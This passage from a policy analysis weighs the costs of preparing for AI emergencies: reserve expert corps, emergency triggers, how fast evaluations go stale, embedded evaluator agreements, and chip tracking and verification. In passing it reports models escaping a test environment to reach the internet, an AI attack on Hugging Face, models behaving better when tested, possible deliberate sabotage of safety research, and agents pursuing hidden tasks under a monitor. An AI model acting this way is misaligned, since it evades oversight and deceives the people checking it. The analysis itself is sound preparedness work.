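This comes to $45,000 per member. The first year would cost about $1 million more because everyone would need a clearance. Calling up all 200 members for 30 working days would add $3.8 million in pay. The retainer is the least certain figure. A retainer of $50,000 per member would raise the total to $17 million.

Employing 200 people full time at the same $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year. The reserve costs less than a fifth of that, and it is cheaper per person who responds as long as at least about one in six members respond when called.

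But permanent staff also work between emergencies, so they are the better purchase if their ordinary work, such as testing new models, is worth more than $41 million a year. O'Brien and colleagues argue that hiring hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible under federal pay limits. The pay limits are the stronger objection. Even at $1 million each, 200 specialists would cost $200 million a year, which is less than Germany budgets for its vaccine contracts. But an agency is not allowed to offer such a salary, and most people who can earn several times the ceiling elsewhere will decline.

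A reserve cannot fully replace permanent staff. Federal guidance requires agencies that use contractors for critical work to keep enough in-house expertise to judge the contractors' advice and consider alternatives. Twenty full-time specialists would add $5 million a year, bringing the total to $14 million. This mix seems better than relying only on a reserve or only on permanent staff.

To be worth $9 million, the reserve would have to prevent about $450 million of harm when it succeeds. This assumes a 5% chance each year of an emergency that needs it, and a 40% chance that officials call it up in time, enough members arrive and their work helps. The winter storm that damaged the Texas power grid in 2021 killed more than 200 people and cost tens of billions of dollars. If an AI failure caused a $20 billion blackout, the reserve would need to prevent a little over 2% of the damage, which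 it might do by shortening the blackout by a few hours.

### Plans, triggers and draft rules

Experts also need someone to report to and a plan that gives that person authority to act. Three policy institutes have proposed ways to prepare both.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) considers emergencies in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system. It recommends that governments and developers agree on how to define these emergencies and on their warning signs, and that developers practise escalating an alarm and containing the system. It also suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting.

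CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) covers a wider range of risks to American security. It recommends contingency plans for particular AI dangers, regular exercises with companies and a formal review after each incident. It also asks officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, for use only if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

Chatham House, a British think tank, concentrates on agreements between countries and on emergency powers. It proposes that governments write the powers in advance, to take effect automatically under specified conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary limits on AI systems and contact their foreign counterparts, subject to court review. Experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes would form rapid-response teams.

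These proposals mostly fit together, but automatic activation is a problem. Somani and colleagues find no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. A government can't sensibly make "loss of control" an automatic legal trigger while experts disagree about how to recognize it.

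A legal power to request records could start with events that are easier to recognise, such as the theft of a model or a model's unauthorised access to the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained such access, which CNAS describes as the first publicly known incident of its kind. An official could request the records of a similar incident without first determining what the model was trying to do.

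The trigger should also depend on which power it activates. Suppose a demand for records costs a company $1 million and avoids $50 million of harm if the danger is real. Under the earlier rule, officials should make the demand once the probability of danger exceeds 2%. If shutting down a widely used service costs $500 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, they should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. So the power to demand records could take effect automatically after a specified event, while a shutdown would need a decision by a named official.

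CNAS's plan for compulsory testing also needs a trigger. Unless officials decide beforehand what would show that voluntary sharing is inadequate, they can always give it more time. A simple test would be whether a company has refused a request or missed a deadline twice in a year.

Draft rules are among the cheapest preparations. Five lawyers and engineers at $250,000 each could maintain a set of them for $1.25 million a year. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which committed countries to phasing down a group of gases used in refrigeration, as an example of early drafting. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so negotiators could move relatively quickly once governments were willing, though the draft did not by itself make them willing. The amendment also dealt with known chemicals, whereas an AI rule may refer to tests or model sizes that are obsolete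 within a year. Chatham House suggests drafting in separate modules so that officials could update one part without reopening the rest.

Contact points cost even less, but a quick reply does not guarantee action. The mask maker who wrote to the US health department in January 2020 got a reply the same day, yet his spare production lines stayed idle. A company's emergency contact needs permission to share information, and the government official needs permission to spend money. Exercises are a good way to check that both have these permissions. Former officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge.

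Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' own safety policies neglect coordinated response. Somani and colleagues' findings support this, since the companies' published frameworks do not yet set out a consistent way to escalate an alarm. Companies have less economic incentive to pay for a shared alarm system, which mostly helps their competitors and the public, than to test their own models, which reduces their own risk. A company will not spend $3 million on a system that prevents $10 million of harm if only $1 million of that harm would fall on the company, unless others contribute or a law requires it. Governments therefore have more reason to fund joint exercises and shared channels than to duplicate tests the companies already have reason to run.

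### What is in force and what is only proposed

The existing measures cover parts of an AI emergency, though lawmakers designed several of them for other purposes.

| Capacity | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Short-term American hiring powers; EU Cybersecurity Reserve | National AI Reserve Corps; allied rapid-response teams |
| Contracts | American rules for urgent purchases; advance contracts for disasters | Zero-hour contracts for AI experts |
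| Reporting | Incident rules in California and the EU | Wider compulsory reporting and testing |
| Powers | Priority for certain government orders under the Defense Production Act | Contingency powers with AI-specific triggers |
| Exercises | Cyber Europe, held in June 2026 | Regular AI exercises with companies |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A 15-day deadline is suitable for learning from an incident but too slow for starting a response, so a fast response depends largely on whether companies recognise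 imminent danger.

American agencies can already skip full competition when a purchase is unusually urgent, and the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill certain government orders before those of other customers. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how useful the act would be for obtaining experts. An order for an engineer's best judgment is harder to define than an order for computer chips.

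Europe has a similar gap between law and practice. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act provides for reviews after major cyber incidents, but at the end of 2025 ENISA was still finalising the draft procedure for these reviews. Finishing such a procedure takes a few officials some months, and it is much harder to do well in the weeks after an attack, when the same officials are busy with the recovery.

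## AI evaluation and safety research

In an AI emergency, officials would want to know what the faulty model can do and whether other models share the fault. A testing team can tell them only if its tests are still difficult for current models. Keeping such a team on standby is harder than its small size and modest equipment suggest, because its tests go out of date much faster than a vaccine production line or a submarine designer's skills.

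### How quickly tests go out of date

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

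A test set can measure the best models only while it contains tasks they usually fail. If the best model's horizon is h and the longest tasks take people L hours, the set stays useful for about

3.6 × log₂(L/h) months

| Longest tasks, as a multiple of the best model's horizon | Length today | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 hours | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 108 hours | 7 months |
| 10 | 270 hours | 12 months |
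| 100 | 2,700 hours | 24 months |

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so it added longer ones in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged set as already "nearly saturated".

The estimate of a tenfold yearly rise in time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put the yearly rise between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress.

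How hard it is to raise the time horizon tenfold also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this irregularity is mostly below half an hour, so it matters little for current models.

Growth in time horizons could still slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no sign of one yet. At the pre-2024 pace of about threefold a year, a set with tasks four times as long as the best model's horizon would last 15 months instead of seven.

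### What it costs to keep up

Writing much longer tasks in advance is expensive because people have to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same rate, 50 tasks of 270 hours would cost over $8 million, and each attempt would take a specialist seven weeks. Tasks of 2,700 hours would take each person about 16 months, and the best model's time horizon would rise about twentyfold in that time.

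So if a team keeps timing people, the cost of staying current rises about tenfold a year, and a team with a fixed budget falls behind even if it never stops work. Suppose a team has 20 staff, roughly the size of CAISI, who cost $250,000 each, or $5 million a year. A set of 50 tasks with fourfold headroom costs $3.4 million and lasts seven months, and its replacement costs $13.5 million. In the first year the team would spend more than three times as much on timing people as on salaries.

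Evaluators will probably use cheaper methods instead, such as expert estimates of how long a task would take. METR already uses estimates for tasks that no human tester completed. The results will be less certain, but an official in an emergency may only need to know whether a model has one specific dangerous capability.

AI can't yet take over test design. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

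Evaluation methods go out of date, as tasks do. METR used to run randomised trials that compared how fast programmers worked with and without AI. It now considers that method unreliable, partly because some programmers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks they expect AI to help with most. Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a worse problem because, according to METR, models typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether they are feasible.

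A team that stopped for a year would therefore come back with tasks about a tenth as long as it needed and some methods that no longer worked. If its longest tasks had been four times the best model's horizon when it stopped, the best model's horizon would be two and a half times the length of those tasks when it returned. The team could then learn that the model passes every task, but that would not help much in an emergency.

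Cold standby is therefore close to worthless here. A team on warm standby has to work continuously, testing each important new model as it appears, much as the vaccine plant in Halle stays in practice by serving other customers. The team's surge capacity is the people it can move from routine tests to an emergency.

### Access agreed in advance

Evaluators also need access to the model and to the company's records of the model's training and use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

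An agreement on access is a real option in its own right. The evaluator gets the right to look inside the company before anyone knows what there will be to look for. Until recently such rights were weak. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's report from August 2026, they had only the report itself to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. (It didn't, and it redacted nothing.)

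Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for METR in October. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of the other three, Apollo Research and Transluce study how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | Main limits |
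|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
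| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models and selected internal tests of their behavior | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides what falls within the redaction categories. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

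OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work.

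### How much time standing access would save

Altman made the promise on 12 September. OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November, and Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, about 12 weeks after the promise. Anthropic had METR in its offices within about six weeks of its own commitment.

The investigation adds to that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff had access to Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. They published the study a week later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had an assessment window of only a month at four companies, but it came out two months after the window closed.

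An investigation that starts from nothing might need six to 12 weeks of preparation and another four to 11 weeks of work. Standing access removes most of the preparation and probably some of the work, because the assessors already know which records exist and whom to ask. The saving would be smaller if a frightened company signed an agreement within days, but a company that fears lawsuits could take longer than usual.

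Suppose standing access saves eight weeks in an emergency, and the yearly chance of an emergency is 5%. Six assessors at $250,000 each cost $1.5 million a year, so standing access pays for itself if each week of delay would do at least $3.75 million of harm. If only half of emergencies fall within the agreed scope, the threshold rises to $7.5 million. In an emergency at a leading AI company, a week of delay seems likely to do more harm than that.

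The weak points of these agreements are their scope and expiry dates. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI ends in mid-January 2027. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment early that year but have not settled the details. If a model misbehaved between the two assessments, or in a training run that no agreement covers, the assessors would have to negotiate access again. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A better agreement would include an emergency clause that automatically widens the scope after a serious incident and stays in force between assessments.

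METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Officials handling an emergency would need to see that evidence, even if it stayed secret from the public. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is not a public authority. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A clause that lets assessors brief a named official in confidence would be quicker than a subpoena.

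Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR's staff depend on the company's agreement. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Can safety research wait?

Testing may show that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe. Finding out how takes research, and people disagree about how much of it to fund now.

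In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work done close to a danger is better informed, but that training people and building a field have to start early. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later added that some safety research has to happen in sequence, with each result depending on the one before, so hiring ten times as many people doesn't make it ten times faster. Much of what researchers know is also tacit, like the submarine designers' skills, and newcomers learn it by working alongside experienced researchers.

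Basic evaluation methods are also still missing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of how humans might lose control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a system might undermine human control. A company can report good scores on safety benchmarks when its training has only taught the model to do well on them. It seems unlikely that people could develop and agree on better measures during an emergency.

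OpenAI's best-known safety plan, from 2023, was to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then run it with a great deal of computing power. If that works, a dollar or an hour of computing time will produce far more research later than it does now, which is a reason to save both.

Recent evidence makes the second view more plausible than it was in 2023. Most of the METR team that studied Anthropic concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) estimates a similar speedup, roughly tenfold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*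 by working backward from the company's overall progress.

Researchers also have to run experiments, so if they work ten times faster, research speeds up by less than ten times. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of research is the square root of the product of labor and computing power for experiments. Ten times the labor with the same computing power makes research only about 3.2 times faster.

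These estimates are for research that makes AI more capable. Safety research may gain less, because more of it depends on judgments that nobody can check automatically. Designing evaluations is a kind of safety research, and METR's staff found the AI-designed ones useless.

Suppose a safety method needs four sequential steps, each taking six months without AI, and a warning comes six months before the method has to work. Both durations are invented. The table uses Cotra's model to compare starting from nothing with starting after a small programme has finished the first step.

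| AI multiplies labor by | Computing power | All four steps | Last three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Unchanged | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 | Four times as much | 3.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 | Unchanged | 13.9 months | 10.4 months |
| 3 | Four times as much | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |

If AI helps a great deal, the researchers need only an early first step or a reserve of computing power, but if it helps only moderately, they need both. Saving everything for later and starting early without extra computing power each work in only one of the four cases.

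People also have to check the results, because a model that would undermine human control might do bad safety research on purpose. METR has begun to study how well AI systems can tamper with evaluations. Training people to spot such sabotage takes years, and there may not be that much time. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

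There is a strong case for spending early on people and on the first steps of long projects. Money for large experiments is probably worth saving if a better model could soon run them more cheaply.

### What a small programme can preserve

The table starts with whatever goes out of date fastest. The times are rough judgments, based on the present pace of progress.

| What to preserve | Useful life without upkeep | Upkeep |
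|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Months | Write longer ones and keep them secret |
| Access agreements | Until the pilot ends, sometimes six weeks | Renew before they expire |
| Test environments, the simulated workplaces in which models act | Less than a year | Run each major new model in them |
| Practical skill in testing models | About a year | Keep people on routine tests |
| Open software tools | A year or more | Pay somebody to maintain them |
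| General research training | Many years | Continue some research |

METR gave AI agents a hidden second task and had another model watch for it. How often the monitor caught the agents depended partly on how capable it was relative to them. This finding may still hold for the next generation of models, while a score on a fixed set of tasks soon means little.

Computing power is difficult to store, because chips lose value as better ones appear. A safety programme should therefore reserve a share of whatever chips a company is using at the time. At an invented price of $2 an hour per chip, keeping 1,000 chips idle for a year costs $17.5 million. The company could instead use them for ordinary work that it is willing to interrupt. If interruptible time sells for 10% less, the reserve costs about $1.8 million a year. The company has to save the work's progress often, or it will resist every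 interruption.

The right also has to be enforceable. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give its new safety team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Other teams always have a use for the same chips, and they will want them most when competition is fiercest, which may be when the safety researchers need them too. An agreement would be more reliable if it named the person who can call on the reserve and set a deadline for handing over the chips. An outside assessor could then request a small part of the reserve without notice once or twice a year to check that the chips arrive.

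## Chip safeguards, verification and secure data centres

A company that has reserved chips for safety researchers can hand them over within hours. Several proposed chip safeguards would take much longer because they need new circuits, which nobody can add to a chip that has left the factory. A government that waits for a clear warning before ordering such a safeguard will get it years later, and at first only in the newest chips.

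*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses features that would report a chip's location or how people use it. Other features could block calculations that an agreement forbids. Researchers can't yet know which features policymakers will want. The paper argues that early work would let policymakers choose, and that research "cannot be purely reactive" because changes to chips take so long to reach the market.

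### From research to the installed stock

A new hardware safeguard goes through five stages. Researchers find a method, engineers design it into a chip, and specialists try to break it. Factories then make the new chips, which slowly come to outnumber the old ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, roughly estimate that adding a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case to existing servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time needed for them to become widespread.

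| Stage | Rough time | Cheap to do in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Years for most methods | Yes |
| Design and security testing | Under 2 years for an added processor; at least 2 for a chip that can run AI models but not train them | Yes, on prototypes |
| Manufacture | Months to years for devices that monitor chips from outside | No, because the cost rises with every unit |
| Spread | 30 months to reach 90% of computing power, at present growth | No, but it can begin early |

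The first three estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, and the last from the calculation below.

Security testing is probably the best stage to pay for early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a flaw in a chip's security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, replacing one million would cost $30 billion. Employing 100 testers for two years at $500,000 each per year would cost $100 million, which would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a flaw by a third of a percentage point.

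Money can also speed up the design of hardware safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a defence contract with the chip designer Nvidia to develop them. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritise this work.

The spread is harder to hurry, because it depends on how quickly buyers add new chips. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If that growth is steady and nobody retires any chips, the total in use doubles every nine months too. Nine months after a change, the chips sold since then hold as much computing power as all the earlier ones together. After t months their share of the total is

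1 − 2^(−t/9)

This gives 50% after nine months, 75% after 18 and 90% after 30. A delay before the first shipment pushes each date back by the same amount.

| Share of computing power with the safeguard | New chips ship at once | They ship after 12 months | They ship after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 42 months | 54 months |

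The delay does more harm than one would expect from these dates, because chips sold in the meantime never get the safeguard. Waiting one year multiplies the unprotected computing power by about 2.5, and waiting two years by more than six.

The new chips would also spread more slowly if the AI boom slowed. If sales stopped growing on the day of the change, the new chips would need 13 months to reach half of the total and 39 months to reach three quarters. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, though they are not statistically significant. Retiring old chips would speed this up, and a government that needed to move quickly could pay owners to do it.

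The share of chips that needs safeguards depends on the purpose. Location checks on half of all exported chips would make smuggling riskier. A ban on large training runs needs much higher coverage, because a country could do the forbidden training on its unprotected chips. Those chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a given model by about two thirds every year. After 27 months, the old, unprotected chips would provide only an eighth of total computing power, but they could train models that would have needed nearly 12 times as much computing power at the start.

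One way to avoid the delay is to build a feature into every new chip now and leave it switched off. Activating it later might take weeks. If the feature added $100 to a $30,000 chip (again, invented figures), it would raise the price by about 0.3%. It would have to be secure from the first day, though, because an attacker might switch it on.

### Location checks by software

Software can add location reporting to chips already in use. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to update their built-in software. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

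The most promising method of verifying a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, which is too long for it to appear local.

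The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it from the chip can put it on a computer in Singapore and have that computer respond in the chip's place.

Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared timed signals with GPS, inventory software and several kinds of inspection. They judged only timed signals and physical inspections accurate and secure enough, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Inspectors would still be useful for following up a suspicious signal, because timed signals are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to find the right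 warehouse. A video inspection would be cheaper than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a smuggler could stage it or fake the pictures with AI.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips, will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date. The software estimates chips' locations partly from signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so the software covers fewer chips than were smuggled in those two years. It should become more useful as it covers more chips, because a chip that suddenly stops reporting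 gives investigators a lead.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

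According to Faisal, the act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the advanced AI chips they send abroad, either by checking their locations or by monitoring inventories. The committee's version gives the department up to a year to do so. If the final text keeps that limit and the department takes the full year, untracked computing power abroad could grow about 2.5-fold before the rule applies, assuming exports grow as fast as world sales. The rule covers chips that companies export or transfer, so someone would also have to persuade the owners of older chips to install the software.

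Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the deadline and to the wording on inspections, which would let the department choose "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection to the wording is a good one, and tests of standby factories should be unannounced for the same reason.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

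The administration may be less eager than Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the proper restrictions were already in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### What inspectors of an international agreement would need

Export checks mostly have to catch smugglers, but an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would have to work even if either government tried to cheat.

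Nuclear inspectors can tell from the enrichment of uranium whether a plant is making reactor fuel or weapons material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no such physical trace. The same chips could run a model for customers one day and train a forbidden model the next.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. They could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if both governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips and small data centres are easy to hide. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about six megawatts of power, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites could together carry out a training run that needs 100,000 chips.

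The next step is to account for what the chips do. A country with 100,000 declared chips has 876 million chip-hours available a year. If a forbidden training run takes 50 million chip-hours (an invented figure), inspectors would have to account for more than 94% of the chips' time to rule one out. If better algorithms cut the chip-hours needed by two thirds within a year, inspectors would then have to account for 98%.

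Inspectors could check a country's records by rerunning a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If 1% of the entries are false and a rerun always exposes a false entry, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however many entries there are. So the facility that reruns the work can be small. But both governments would have to trust it with secret code, and trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in its hardware.

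Limiting the connections between chips would require less access to secrets. Inspectors could allow groups of 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still run models that answer text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical monitoring.

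A government could prototype much of this now with a willing domestic company. Engineers could test the connection limits in one data centre while a second team tried to get around them. They could also measure power use and communication during known tasks, and use the measurements to train software to recognise each kind of task. Scher and Thiergart think such software could be ready in less than two years. Earlier classifiers worked well, but nobody was trying to fool them, so a prototype should include people who try to disguise a training run as ordinary work.

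A domestic trial provides much less evidence about whether a rival government would trust the equipment. To find that out, experts from both sides would have to design and inspect the equipment together, preferably before either side needed it.

### Building the ability to halt AI development

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. In 2025 Peter Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's governance team, proposed that governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI, a system of laws, institutions and technical tools that could restrict AI development worldwide. They want governments to build it first and eventually use it for an internationally coordinated halt.

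Building the system before deciding to use it resembles a compound option. Governments that disagree about whether a halt is necessary may still agree that they want to be able to order one. If they wait until they agree on a halt, they will have to locate chips and develop verification tools during the emergency. Scher and Thiergart list the steps that need an early start, including tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain, protecting models from theft, and developing secure processors.

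Their own report also gives a reason to think the delay might be shorter. They believe verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, given enough political will, because physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. The value of preparing in advance therefore depends heavily on how much access governments would give foreign inspectors in a crisis. Governments would probably give more than they would today, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China opening every military data centre. Secure processors are worth developing mainly because they could reveal less than physical inspections would.

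The ability to halt development also loses value as training becomes more efficient. It works best while dangerous systems need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find. Once fewer chips are enough, inspectors have to monitor many more sites, and if people can run a dangerous model on ordinary computers, monitoring may fail altogether. This is a reason to build the ability soon, but it also makes a late start less worthwhile.

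Even if the system worked, governments would have to use it in time. A chip registry and trained inspectors remove the technical delay, but two rival governments must still agree that it is time to use the system.

### Misuse, security flaws and cost

A government that could stop advanced chips from working might use that power against a competitor, an ally or its domestic opponents. Critics of the Chip Security Act raise a version of this worry. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters answer that, under its 2025 text, the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a feature that disables chips outside an approved area. That is a good answer for the bill, but the worry still applies to a worldwide ability to halt AI, which needs some means of stopping people who refuse to comply.

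Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make misuse harder, but it would also let any one of them block a justified shutdown. Relying on inspectors and power switches instead of remote commands would help more, because shutting down a data centre would then require people on site, making it slower and much harder to do secretly.

Security flaws are a separate danger. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would give attackers a new way in. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, wrote that chip tracking was not yet viable and might do more harm than good. The claim about viability looks weaker now that Nvidia runs such a system. Whether tracking does more harm than good depends on what the safeguard can do. Attackers who break a simple location check may learn where a chip is or make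 it report a false location, while those who break a shutdown feature might disable every service that depends on the chips.

It would be reasonable to deploy location reporting while it is still imperfect, but to hold back any mechanism that can stop a chip from working until it has withstood years of attempts to break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security problems of safeguards inside chips severe and unsolved, so such mechanisms may not be ready for a long time.

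The cost to companies also varies with the safeguard. Location software is cheap, though foreign customers may dislike it enough to buy from a competitor. A case that destroys the chip when it detects tampering could cost more, because false alarms would destroy working chips. If they destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the owner of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year, plus the cost of interruptions. Connection limits could be more expensive still, because chips that can't take part in large training runs are worth less to a company that may want to train models later.

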